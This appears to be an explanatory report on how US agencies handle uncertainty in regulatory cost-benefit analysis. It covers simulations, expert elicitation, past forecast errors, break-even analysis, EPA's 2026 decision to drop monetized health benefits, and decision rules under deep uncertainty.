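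A simulation would produce figures close to the formula's earlier ones, such as the mean of $122 million. It is needed when no simple formula exists, for instance because makers would withdraw the battery if the switch cost too much.

With 100 draws, the simulated mean would typically be off by about $27 million, and with 10,000 by less than $3 million.

The analyst also has to tell the computer which inputs move together. Baxter and colleagues give the example of drawing height and weight separately, which produces people six feet tall who weigh 100 pounds. Similarly, each draw should use the same number of batteries for both costs and benefits. If the analyst simulates costs and benefits separately and then subtracts, some draws will combine the costs of 30 million users with the benefits of 3 million, and the range of net benefits will usually be too wide.

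A simulation varies only what the analyst allows to vary. EPA's range of 21 to 30 deaths for arsenic left out uncertainty about the shape of the dose-response curve, and running more draws from the same inputs would not have added it. An analyst can include this uncertainty by giving each curve a probability, but someone has to supply those probabilities.

### When the mean and the median disagree

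Suppose a simulation gives a lognormal benefit with a median of $100 million a year and a 90 percent range extending ninefold in either direction, from $11 million to $900 million. The standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln 9 ÷ 1.645 = 1.34. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median × e^(σ²/2), which here is $244 million. The most likely value, at the peak of the curve, is about $17 million.

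If the rule costs $150 million a year, it loses $50 million at the median and gains $94 million at the mean, so whether it passes depends on the summary chosen, as it did for the home battery. Circular A-4 offers little guidance on which to use, since it lists both the mean and the median as examples of expected value, although only the mean is one.

The mean is the better guide to total gains and losses across many rules, but it depends heavily on the upper tail, where there is the least evidence. In this example, the top 5 percent of outcomes contribute 38 percent of the mean. If the analyst rules out benefits above $900 million as impossible and discards those draws, the mean falls to $160 million, barely more than the cost.

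The mean also rises when the analyst becomes less certain, even if the median stays at $100 million.

| 90% range, either side of the median | Mean benefit | Mean net benefit at a cost of $150 million | Chance that the rule pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $125 million | −$25 million | 27% |
| Fivefold | $161 million | +$11 million | 34% |
| Ninefold | $244 million | +$94 million | 38% |
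| Thirtyfold | $848 million | +$698 million | 42% |
| Hundredfold | $5.0 billion | +$4.9 billion | 44% |

An agency that wants the rule to pass can therefore make the analysis favor it by reporting more uncertainty about the benefits. Reporting more uncertainty about the costs has the opposite effect. The agency needs as much evidence for the width of the range as for the central estimate.

### Twelve experts on fine particles

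When data can't supply a distribution, an agency can ask experts for one, a method called expert elicitation. EPA tried this for its air pollution rules, on the effect of fine particles on deaths. Avoided deaths made up 85 to 95 percent of the monetized benefits in several major EPA analyses. In its simulations, EPA had relied mainly on the statistical error reported in published studies, which doesn't cover the possibility that a study is biased or that the link isn't causal. In 2002 the National Academies recommended adding probabilities based on expert judgement.

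The consultancy Industrial Economics carried out *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) for EPA, following a pilot with five experts. Other scientists nominated the 12 people for the full study: eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and a physician. The 12 met for a workshop in January 2006, and each then gave an interview of about eight hours.

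The interviewers first asked the experts how particles might kill, which studies were most reliable, what could have biased those studies, and how likely it was that the relationship was causal. They then asked by what percentage yearly adult deaths would fall if average fine-particle levels fell by one microgram per cubic metre. Each expert gave a 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile, saw the answer plotted on a screen, and adjusted it. In June the group discussed everyone's results without names attached. Nobody pressed them to agree, and only one expert changed their percentiles afterwards.

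The experts' medians ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 percent. With roughly 2.4 million adult deaths a year, that is about 17,000 to 38,000 deaths avoided, a fairly narrow spread for such a contested question. The experts differed more about causation. Ten put the chance of a causal relationship at 90 percent or higher, one at 70 percent and one at 35 percent. Almost all the experts gave wider ranges than the most influential studies had reported.

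The 12 panel members all relied on the same core set of long-term studies, mainly two that had followed large groups of Americans, so they were not independent sources. The panel included Douglas Dockery and Arden Pope, who had led well-known analyses of those groups. If both studies have the same flaw, it probably affects most of the members' judgments too.

For its rules, EPA usually published a separate result for each expert next to its own simulation. It did not merge the experts' answers into one distribution. It also drew on the elicitation when it chose the main dose-response estimate for its 2011 review of the Clean Air Act.

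*Uncertainty in the Cost-Effectiveness of Federal Air Quality Regulations* (Krutilla, Good and Graham, 2015) combined the judgements and applied them to nine rules, including the mercury limits for power plants. Its 90 percent ranges extended from lifesaving benefits that covered the rules' costs to no lives saved.

The bottom of the 90 percent range is zero because it falls at the 5 percent mark, and the 12 experts, weighted equally, give an average probability of about 10 percent that particles have no causal effect. Two of the experts account for three-quarters of that 10 percent. Doubt about causation lowers the expected number of deaths avoided by only about a tenth, so it is a poor reason to leave those deaths out of the monetary total, as EPA has done since January 2026.

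### How often agencies comply

Agencies had seldom attempted this kind of analysis before 2003, and the billion-dollar requirement changed that only partly. Jaffe and Stavins (2007), in *On the value of formal assessment of uncertainty in regulatory analysis*, found that regulatory analyses had rarely included formal assessments of uncertainty. Fraas and Lutter (2010), in *The Challenges of Improving the Economic Analysis of Pending Regulations*, checked whether the analyses for 13 major EPA rules issued from 2005 to 2009 quantified uncertainty in the dose-response relationship, in people's exposure and in costs. The number of analyses that quantified all three was the same as the number that quantified none, and most did not quantify uncertainty in exposure or costs.

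Fraas and Lutter were lenient in accepting EPA's practice of listing the 12 experts' results one by one, which they called a pass for effort. By contrast, 11 of the 13 analyses gave results at both required discount rates, which an agency can add at the last minute. The two drinking water rules scored best overall, and were the only two for which Congress had written its own detailed requirements for the analysis.

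Stavins argued in Grist's *What baseball can teach policymakers* that formal methods need little extra effort, because agencies already collect much of the data and the software runs in an ordinary spreadsheet. That is true of running the simulation, but developing good probability distributions can take much longer. The fine-particle elicitation took about two years.

The ranges that Fraas and Lutter collected show where EPA was willing to admit uncertainty.

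| EPA rule | Yearly benefits | High ÷ low | Yearly costs | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution that crosses state lines (2005) | $11.9–151.8 billion | 13 | $1.7–1.9 billion | 1.1 |
| Fine particles in air (2006) | $3.8–39.9 billion | 10 | $2.6–2.8 billion | 1.1 |
| Ozone in air (2008) | $1.6–14.9 billion | 9 | $6.7–7.7 billion | 1.2 |
| Lead in air (2008) | $0.5–5.2 billion | 11 | $0.1–2.2 billion | 20 |
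| Disinfection by-products in water (2006) | $0.6–1.5 billion | 2.5 | $74–76 million | 1.0 |

Apart from lead, the cost ranges in the table are narrow. In eight of the 13 analyses, the high cost estimate was less than 1.4 times the low one, and another two gave a single figure.

### How wrong past forecasts were

A retrospective review estimates what a rule cost and achieved after it took effect. Comparing many such reviews with the original forecasts gives a rough idea of how wide a forecast's range should be.

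| Comparison | Sample | Forecast too high | About right | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, Harrington and colleagues (2000) | 28 rules | 14 | up to 11 | 3 |
| Ratio of benefits to costs, OMB (2005) | 47 rules | 22 | 11 | 14 |
| Ratio of benefits to costs, Winston Harrington (2006) | 61 rules | 21 | 16 | 24 |
| Benefits, Resources for the Future case studies | 22 regulations or requirements | 10 | 6 | 6 |

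The first row comes from *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), which counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 25 percent of the outcome. At least 17 of the 28 forecasts were not, so cost ranges as narrow as most of EPA's are hard to believe.

Harrington and colleagues found that agencies often predicted the cost per unit fairly well but overestimated how much a rule would change, because they had misjudged the baseline or some companies had not complied. In such cases, the rule cost less than predicted partly because it achieved less, and its benefits probably fell short too. Where agencies overestimated the unit cost, the main reason seemed to be unforeseen innovation, especially under rules that gave companies a financial incentive to cut pollution and let them choose the method. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions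 in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) adds that a rule can speed up innovation by enlarging the market for control equipment, but that there is too little data to model this.

The 2005 comparison by OMB, the White House budget office, was less favourable to the agencies. OMB found that they had overestimated benefits in 40 percent of cases and underestimated them in 2 percent. Their errors on costs were more balanced, with 34 percent of estimates too high and 26 percent too low. The next year Harrington enlarged the sample and found no clear bias in the ratio of benefits to costs.

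The newer evidence is similar but thin. EPA's 2014 retrospective cost study covered only four cases, among them the arsenic limit, and found some signs of overestimated costs but not enough data for a firm conclusion. Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018) made 34 comparisons across nine case studies from the research institute Resources for the Future and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The table's benefit figures come from the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, which counted a forecast as too high if it overshot by 25 percent or more. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) gathered peer-reviewed studies of 13 significant EPA rules, but most of them examined how companies had complied and did not add up the total cost.

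None of these samples is random, because researchers study rules that left usable data, and the same well-documented rules turn up in several reviews. Companies that closed and products that never appeared are usually missing, which makes costs look lower. The "actual" figures are also partly estimates, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule.

Surveys that average the ratio of forecast to actual cost can also mislead, because they will find overestimation even where agencies have no bias. For example, if one forecast is twice the actual cost and another is half of it, the errors are equal in proportion, but the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25.

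### From past errors to a range

The counts still allow a rough calculation if we assume that the ratio of forecast to actual cost is lognormal. In Harrington's 28 rules, half the forecasts were more than 25 percent too high, so the median ratio is about 1.25. About 11 percent were more than 25 percent too low. A lognormal curve that fits both facts has a 90 percent range from about half its median to twice its median. For a forecast of $100 million, the curve gives a median actual cost of about $80 million and a 90 percent range of roughly $40 million to $160 million.

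This result is fragile. In an earlier version of the study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, 12 of 25 forecasts were too high and six were too low. Those counts give a range of $27 million to $250 million, or about threefold in each direction. The benefit comparisons in the table also imply roughly threefold. But some of Morgenstern's comparisons check a rule's effectiveness, such as how far emissions fell, and that can't reveal an error in the estimated harm from each tonne.

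### A technology with no record

All these rules dealt with established industries, and most with familiar hazards. For a new technology, a twofold range for costs and a threefold range for benefits should therefore be close to the minimum, and the analyst has to add uncertainty about the hazard itself. If the ordinary forecasting error is threefold, experts' estimates of the hazard are uncertain by a factor of ten, and the two are independent, the combined uncertainty is about thirteenfold in either direction. Most of that comes from the hazard, so better cost forecasting would hardly narrow the range.

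The errors in a simulation's inputs may also be correlated. The three main errors in the 1984 airbag forecast all exaggerated the benefit, and they compounded. An analyst without data on how the errors are correlated can run the simulation once with independent inputs and once with strongly correlated ones, and publish both results.

The record doesn't justify a fixed correction either, such as cutting every cost forecast by a fifth because past forecasts were typically that much too high. Costs came in below forecast partly because compliance was weak and partly because of innovation in equipment that engineers already understood. A new industry might innovate faster, or the rule might remove its products from the market, an effect that few of these reviews would have detected.

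Because widening the range can turn an estimated net loss into a net gain, the agency should choose the range before it calculates net benefits and say which past forecasts or expert judgements it is based on. It should then report the median net benefit, the mean, and the mean without the most extreme draws. If some of these are positive and others negative, the reader needs to know that the sign depends on outcomes for which there is almost no evidence.

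An agency can also make its next forecast easier to check. The White House speech *Regulation in an Uncertain World* (2012) urged agencies to write rules so that analysts could evaluate their effects later, and to run randomised trials before proposing them. For the home battery, that would mean recording sales, fires and the price of the switch from the start, and fitting the switch to a random sample of batteries before proposing the rule. At the central risk of 2.5 per million a year, there would be few deaths even in a large trial, but it could measure how often the switch cuts the power when it should.

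## Handling effects no one can estimate: break-even analysis, bounds and omission

Simulation and expert elicitation both need some evidence. When an agency thinks it has none, it usually describes the effect in words and leaves it out of the total. OMB's *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025) gives an idea of how common this is. In the year to September 2023, executive agencies issued 30 major rules that did more than transfer money. They put a dollar value on both costs and benefits for 19 of these rules, on only the costs for ten, and on only the benefits for one.

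So 11 of the 30, or 37 percent, lacked a figure for one side. The share of incomplete analyses is probably higher, because an agency can publish both figures and still leave out important effects, as EPA did for arsenic. The report was still the newest edition in spring 2026, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Why we need a regulatory budget*.

Other counts also find that analyses leave benefits unquantified more often than costs. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* cites a study of education rules in which 71 percent of the analyses gave a dollar value for costs and only 4 percent gave one for benefits. One reason is that companies can report what they spend, while benefits often depend on a causal effect that nobody has measured. Masur and Posner suspect that agencies also call benefits unquantifiable to avoid publishing a low estimate.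 An agency that publishes one may have to admit that its rule fails the agency's own cost-benefit test, and then defend the estimate against industry's rival numbers.

### The break-even formula

In a break-even analysis, the agency calculates how large an unknown benefit or probability would have to be for the rule to pay for itself. For a rule against rare disasters, the unknown is usually how often they happen. If the rule costs C a year and prevents a share s of events that each cause a loss L, the break-even yearly probability of an event without the rule is:

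p = C ÷ (s × L)

Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and prevents half of all events, which cost $5 billion each. Then p = $100 million ÷ (0.5 × $5 billion) = 4 percent. The rule pays for itself if, without it, events would happen at least once every 25 years on average. If the rule also has $60 million a year in measurable benefits, the agency first subtracts these from the cost, which lowers the threshold to 1.6 percent.

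The analyst can solve the formula for only one unknown, and so needs figures for everything else. For a new technology, the loss and the share prevented may be guesses too. The table shows how often events would have to happen for the $100 million rule to break even.

| Share of events prevented | Loss of $500 million each | Loss of $5 billion each | Loss of $50 billion each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 a year | One every 2.5 years | One every 25 years |
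| 50% | One every 2.5 years | One every 25 years | One every 250 years |

The thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. If an agency publishes only "one every 25 years", much of its uncertainty is in the inputs behind that figure, and readers may take those inputs for facts.

As with uncertain benefits, the agency should use the average probability rather than the most likely one. Suppose the agency is 90 percent sure that the yearly probability is 0.5 percent but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 40 percent. The average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.45 percent, so the rule passes the 4 percent threshold even though the most likely probability is well below it.

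### Did agencies show that their rules met the threshold?

In 2015 FDA required food factories to identify and control hazards in their production. It estimated that food from these factories caused roughly 900,000 illnesses a year, at a cost of about $2.2 billion, but it could not estimate how many the rule would prevent. The rule would cost about $380 million a year, so it had to prevent about 17 percent of the illnesses to break even.

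The Regulatory Review considers this a successful use of the method because FDA stated the required effectiveness without assuming precise probabilities for rare outbreaks. That seems generous, because FDA had good reasons to expect that the controls would prevent some illness but gave no estimate to compare with the 17 percent. The obvious comparison is with the similar controls that regulators had required for seafood and meat since the 1990s.

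The Department of Justice had a much easier threshold to meet in 2012, when it required prisons to do more to prevent rape. Masur and Posner note that the department put the cost at $468.5 million a year and assigned a money value to preventing a rape, but did not estimate how many rapes the rule would prevent. At roughly $300,000 for a serious case, the rule had to prevent about 1,600 cases a year to break even. The department estimated that more than 200,000 people a year were sexually abused in custody, so a reduction of less than 1 percent would be enough. A critic who rejected the rule on these figures would have to argue that better monitoring and security would achieve almost nothing.

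For terrorism, the main unknown is how often people would attack. The Transportation Security Administration typically reports how often a rule would have to stop an attack for its benefits to equal its costs, and leaves readers to judge whether that is realistic. It did this in its 2016 rule on airport body scanners. The figure is easy to misread because it counts only the attacks the rule stops. If scanners stopped a tenth of attacks, they would stop one every 20 years only if there were an attack every two years.

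In 2011, Mark Stewart and John Mueller calculated how many attacks a year there would have to be for the scanners to justify their cost. They assumed that scanners cost $1.2 billion a year, that a successful attack costs $2 billion to $50 billion, and that scanners reduce the risk by 5 to 10 percent, since other defences might stop an attacker anyway. At the midpoints, the break-even rate is $1.2 billion ÷ (0.075 × $26 billion) = 0.62 attacks a year, or more than one every two years. Terrorists had not brought down a flight from an American airport since September 2001. Existing security partly explains that record, but it is far enough below the break-even rate to be evidence that the scanners were not worth their cost.

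The prison and scanner thresholds are informative because there is something to compare them with.

### Masur and Posner: state a guess and correct it

Masur and Posner reviewed all the major rules that agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. They concluded that in most cases the agency could have put a money value on at least some of the effects it left out. They argue that an agency that doesn't do this cannot know whether the missing benefits exceed the known costs.

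This objection applies equally to a threshold reported without an estimate to compare it with. An official who likes the rule can declare that events are surely more frequent than "4 percent a year", and an opponent can declare the opposite. Any reason either of them has amounts to an estimate. Masur and Posner want agencies to publish such implicit estimates and support them with whatever evidence exists. They reject counting a benefit as zero because it has no number. They also reject weighing costs and benefits without numbers, and write that they do not understand what that could mean.

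Under their proposal, an agency may guess based on its staff's experience, but the rule must include a way to check the guess. The agency must then correct the guess as studies come in and use the same figures as other agencies.

For the $100 million rule, suppose the agency guesses that events would happen once every 20 years without it, or 5 percent a year, which is just above the 4 percent threshold, and gives this guess the same weight as 20 years of observation with one event. Because the rule halves the number of events, ten years under the rule provide as much information as five years without it. If no events happen in those ten years, the estimate falls to one event in 25 years, or 4 percent. If one happens, the estimate rises to two in 25 years, or 8 percent.

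A decade without an event therefore lowers the estimate by a fifth, while a single event raises it by 60 percent. The proposal works much better for common effects, such as food poisoning, than for rare disasters. It also works badly if a technology changes so fast that the events of one decade are of little use for predicting those of the next.

The government tried something similar for climate change. Sunstein's *The Real World of Cost-Benefit Analysis* recounts how a group of agencies agreed in 2010 to value the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $21.40, with a range of $4.70 to $64.90. Every agency had to use these values. The group raised the central figure to about $36 in 2013, after scientists and economists had improved their models. Later changes had more to do with elections. The first Trump administration cut the value to a few dollars, largely by counting only damage inside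 the United States. EPA raised it to about $190 under Biden, and in 2025 Trump disbanded the group. An agency can replace a published guess for political reasons as easily as for scientific ones, but readers can at least see the change.

### Bounds

Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, is more sympathetic to break-even analysis. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), he argued that it is most useful when the agency knows something about the upper or lower bound of the unknown benefit. The rule passes if the lower bound is above the break-even threshold and fails if the upper bound is below it. If the threshold lies between the two, the agency at least knows what it needs to find out. Comparisons with benefits that other agencies have already valued can also help.

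For the $100 million rule, the record can supply an upper bound on the yearly probability of an event. If no event has happened in 100 years, the 3 ÷ N formula puts the 95 percent upper bound at 3 percent a year. This is below the 4 percent threshold, so the rule fails, provided the future resembles the past. After 50 years without an event, the bound is 6 percent, so the rule could pass or fail. For a technology with a ten-year record and no events, the bound is about 30 percent, which rules out very little.

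Lower bounds are often easier to find, because an agency can add up only the benefits it can measure. In 2012 the Coast Guard limited the living organisms that ships may release with their ballast water, which can carry invasive species. Masur and Posner report that the Coast Guard estimated costs of $92 million a year and benefits of $141 million to $240 million, although it could not estimate most of the benefits. Including the missing benefits could not have made the net benefit negative, so the agency could decide whether to regulate without estimating them.

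Masur and Posner argue that when EPA limited carbon dioxide from power plants under Barack Obama, it needed to know the size of the benefits it had left out to decide how strict the limits should be. The estimated net benefits were already $49 billion to $84 billion, but EPA had omitted enough other benefits that an even stricter rule might have been justified.

Sunstein's approach is closer to Masur and Posner's than it first appears, because a bound is also an estimate that someone has to defend. A bound is usually easier to defend than a single guess, and sometimes it is enough to make the decision.

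### Leaving out a number that exists

An agency can also stop publishing a figure it considers too uncertain. EPA did this in January 2026, in a rule on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone and fine particles, and EPA had put a dollar value on the health effects of both for decades. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) described the change as a policy shift "tucked into" a routine update.

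In its analysis of the turbine rule, EPA (2026) argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It listed uncertainties in the health studies, in the value of avoided deaths, and in the assumption that pollution does harm even at low levels. It especially criticized its own shortcut of multiplying tons of pollution by an average national value per ton, since a ton does more harm upwind of a city than in a desert. It also questioned whether to count benefits in places where the air already meets federal standards. Until it is confident in its models, it will report emissions in tons without a dollar value.

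The figures for the 2024 version of the turbine rule come from EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024).

| Yearly amounts | 2024 proposal (2% discount rate) | 2026 final rule (3% discount rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Health benefits | $26.7 million and $92.0 million | No figure |
| Harm from added ammonia and carbon dioxide | $12.1 million and $23.0 million | No figure |
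| Costs | $22.6 million | A saving of $4.8–12.4 million |
| Net benefits | −$8.0 million and +$46.4 million | No figure |

The 2024 proposal was much stricter than the final rule, so the paired figures are estimates for different policies, not the ends of a range.

EPA's criticism of its own shortcut has some merit. In 2024 it had no values per ton for turbines, so it used those for industrial boilers. But when it tried values from power plants and gas pipelines instead, its health estimates changed by no more than 23 percent. The two main estimates differ by a factor of 3.4, which is small compared with the uncertainty about arsenic or mercury.

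In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) responded to each of EPA's arguments. (Hubbell had led the team that built EPA's software for estimating these benefits.) They pointed out that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that several scientific panels had endorsed its methods. Meeting the air standards also doesn't prove that air is safe, because EPA sets the standards partly as a matter of policy, and most evidence suggests that pollution is harmful even below them.

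They also objected that EPA had applied its doubts only to benefits. EPA acknowledged "multiple sources of uncertainty" in its cost estimates but still reported them to three significant figures. Richard Revesz, a law professor who ran OIRA under Biden, told NPR that assuming no harm doesn't mean there is none.

EPA denies making that assumption. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, wrote that the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits (ABC News, 2026). Yet the turbine analysis contains no estimate of lives saved or lost, only tons of pollution and a description of the diseases that pollution causes.

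EPA could have used a break-even analysis instead. The final rule lets large, efficient turbines that run less than 45 percent of the time emit more nitrogen oxides than before. By EPA's figures, the looser limit saves about $26 million per turbine over 30 years at a 3 percent discount rate and adds roughly 117 tons of emissions per turbine each year. The savings therefore exceed the harm only if an extra ton does less than about $11,000 of damage. EPA's 2024 health values were in the tens of thousands of dollars per ton, so this part of the rule would probably have failed the test under those values. The rule also tightens the limits for some other turbines, and EPA's forecast for total emissions up to 2032 ranges from a small cut to a small increase.

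### Where the policy stands

The turbine rule was a small test of the policy. According to an internal email reported in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the new wording would go into all proposals from EPA's air office.

The effect on later rules varies. In February 2026, EPA repealed its 2024 limits on toxic metals from coal plants. It had estimated that the limits would bring $430 million in health and climate benefits over a decade and cost $860 million, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. The monetized benefits were already smaller than the costs, so leaving them out did not change the sign of the net benefits.

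It matters much more for the carbon dioxide standards for power plants, which EPA repealed in September. In 2024 EPA expected the standards to cost industry $0.98 billion a year and bring $6.3 billion a year in health benefits, Great Lakes Now reported. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimates that the health benefits lost through the repeal are worth more than twice EPA's estimated savings.

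EPA also asked a federal appeals court to strike down its 2024 standard for fine particles, which it had estimated would yield net benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032. *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (Daly, 2026) reports that the court refused in June 2026, and the standard remains in force for now. The case was about the standard itself, and no court seems to have ruled yet on whether EPA may leave out the dollar values. The agency has set no date for bringing them back.

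### Choosing between a guess, a bound, a threshold and words

The best choice depends on what the agency knows and on what would change its decision.

- A guess is best when there is any reasonable basis for one, such as a similar product, an earlier rule or a panel of experts. The agency should give a range, explain where it came from, and say what evidence would change it. An uncertainty of three- or even tenfold is not a reason to withhold the figure.
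- A bound is enough if it settles the decision. Agencies should look for one first, because adding up the measurable benefits may already show that the rule passes. To choose between a strict and a loose version, they usually need an estimate of the rest.
- A threshold suits a rule with one important unknown. The analyst should solve for that unknown, vary the other inputs, and print a real frequency or success rate next to the result. If no comparison exists, the agency should say that the threshold does not show whether the rule is worthwhile.
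- Words alone suit effects that have no sensible unit, such as human dignity, which presidents have allowed agencies to consider since 2011. They also suit effects too small to change the ranking of the options. In other cases, the agency should at least say whether the effect favours the rule and how large it would have to be to reverse the result.

An agency should hold costs and benefits to the same standard of evidence. If it leaves a benefit out of the total because the estimate is uncertain by a factor of three, it should also leave out any cost that is equally uncertain.

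## Choosing a rule when even the sign of net benefits is unknown

Sometimes the plausible probabilities of harm lie on both sides of the break-even threshold, and nobody can say which side the true probability is on. The agency still has to choose a policy. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing, and these rules can lead to opposite policies on the same facts.

### One technology, three policies

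Suppose a new technology is worth $100 million to the public but also causes a $1 billion loss if it proves harmful. An agency can leave it alone, ban it, or require safeguards that cost $10 million and cut the loss by 90 percent. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Technology harmless | Technology harmful | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | −900 | −900 | 900 |
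| Safeguards | 90 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Regulatory impact analyses usually compare options by expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. If p is the probability of harm, having no rule is worth 100 − 1,000p, safeguards are worth 90 − 100p, and a ban is worth zero. Under this method, the agency should do nothing if p is below about 1.1 percent, require safeguards if it is between 1.1 and 90 percent, and ban the technology if it is higher. Charles Jones has applied the same method to spending on AI risk, as have Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley.

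In an expected-value calculation, a tiny probability of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, cites the judge Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. At that value, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $600 million, but nobody can measure a reduction that small. Phillips-Robins suggests treating larger claimed benefits with more suspicion and also asking for a convincing qualitative argument.

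Under maximin, the agency compares the worst result of each policy and picks the policy whose worst result is least bad, which here is the ban. The rule doesn't use probabilities or the size of the benefits, so the agency would still choose the ban if the harmless version of the technology were worth $1 trillion instead of $100 million.

Under minimax regret, the agency calculates how much worse each policy could turn out than the best choice in hindsight, and picks the policy for which this largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. If the technology is harmless, a ban is $100 million worse than the best choice. If it is harmful, having no rule costs $900 million more than a ban. Safeguards are never more than $10 million worse than the best choice, so the agency picks them. One drawback is that adding an option the agency would reject can change which policy it chooses. Suppose the agency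 could also run a crash programme that gains $200 million if the technology is harmful and loses $500 million if it isn't. The programme's largest regret is $600 million, so the agency rejects it. But the programme raises the best possible result in the harmful case from zero to $200 million, which increases the largest regret to $210 million for safeguards and $200 million for the ban, so the agency should now choose the ban.

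The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against serious threats before anyone knows how likely they are. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber 2022) describes three versions that Sunstein has proposed for catastrophes. Under the mildest, regulators need only take unlikely disasters into account. Under a stronger version, they should pay for a margin of safety, much as people buy insurance, and under the strongest, they should eliminate the worst case. In the example, the first two versions are compatible with safeguards, while the third requires the ban.

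Farber favors α-maxmin, which scores each policy by a weighted average of its best and worst results, with a weight of α on the worst. In this example the arithmetic is the same as for expected value, so safeguards win for any α from about 1.1 to 90 percent. But α measures how pessimistic the decision-maker wants to be, rather than how likely the harm is. Farber thinks elected officials should make that choice openly instead of leaving it to technical staff. An official could pick α to suit a policy already chosen, but in this example only an extreme value would favor a policy other than safeguards.

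Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, takes more work. Analysts run each policy through hundreds to hundreds of thousands of sets of assumptions, look for conditions in which it fails, redesign it, and try again. They want a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is the best in none. Suppose the agency will accept a loss of up to $100 million. The safeguards meet this standard if they prevent at least 81 percent of the harm. If the harm could be ten times larger, they must prevent 98.1 percent. The agency might add a condition that sales stop if early tests show the safeguards working less well than that. Someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable and which futures to include.

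### Whether an agency can lack a probability

Most of these alternatives to expected value exist because some people think that certain events can't be assigned probabilities. The economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. John Maynard Keynes later gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years as examples of such uncertainty, and wrote, "We simply do not know." John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, think the same of pandemics, nuclear war and "our subjection to robots". They think anyone who puts probabilities on these is misleading people.

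Farber worries that agencies will ignore what they can't quantify. *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2012) points out, for example, that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it couldn't quantify the risk.

Farber also draws on a well-known experiment with two urns. One contains equal numbers of red and blue balls, and the other contains both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single estimate of the chance of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because someone who thinks it has fewer red balls than blue should prefer it for a bet on blue. Many economists regard the preference as a mistake, but Farber thinks it is often sensible outside the laboratory. If two models of a hazard give completely different answers,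 then nobody understands the hazard very well, and the actual outcome may be one that neither model includes.

Phillips-Robins considers deep uncertainty an incoherent idea for policymakers, and follows Milton Friedman, who held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to everything. For example, someone who takes the New York subway tomorrow must think the chance of an attack on it that day is small, even if they say the chance is impossible to estimate.

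An agency's choice doesn't show that it knows the probability of harm. In the example, an agency that requires safeguards is acting as if that probability were between 1.1 and 90 percent, a range too wide to be much of an estimate. It could also have chosen the safeguards by minimax regret, without considering probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, makes a similar point about his two Labradors. One could infer probabilities from how they react to cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

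A more formal argument concerns bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who is 51 percent confident that a statement is true and 51 percent confident that it is false. They would pay 51 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is false. Only one bet can pay, so they lose two cents whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The example shows that a person's probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but it doesn't show that everyone must have probabilities, because a person without any can decline to bet.

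Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against imprecise probabilities using two bets offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But someone who will say only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 80 percent could refuse each bet, since each loses $5 on average at one end of that range, and so miss the certain gain. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much, and that people with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. That seems right, since anyone who considers the two bets together can see that they should take both. Regulators can make the same mistake if they reject two rules separately, each on its own pessimistic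 assumption, when adopting both would guarantee a gain.

Phillips-Robins has a good answer to the objection about declining bets. A pedestrian at a crossing must either cross or stay put, and an agency that does nothing has likewise chosen the first row of the table. However, an agency doesn't need a precise probability to choose a row.

The dispute often matters less in practice than it seems to, because someone can usually give a range. Sunstein believes that uncertainty is real but that regulators rarely face it in pure form. They may not know the probability of a catastrophe, but they may be able to say it is between 2 and 30 percent. In the example, safeguards are the best policy throughout that range. If the range were 0.5 to 5 percent, safeguards would be worth $5.5 million less than no rule at the low end and $35 million more at the high end. An agency can reasonably choose safeguards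 based on those figures without deciding where in the range the probability falls.

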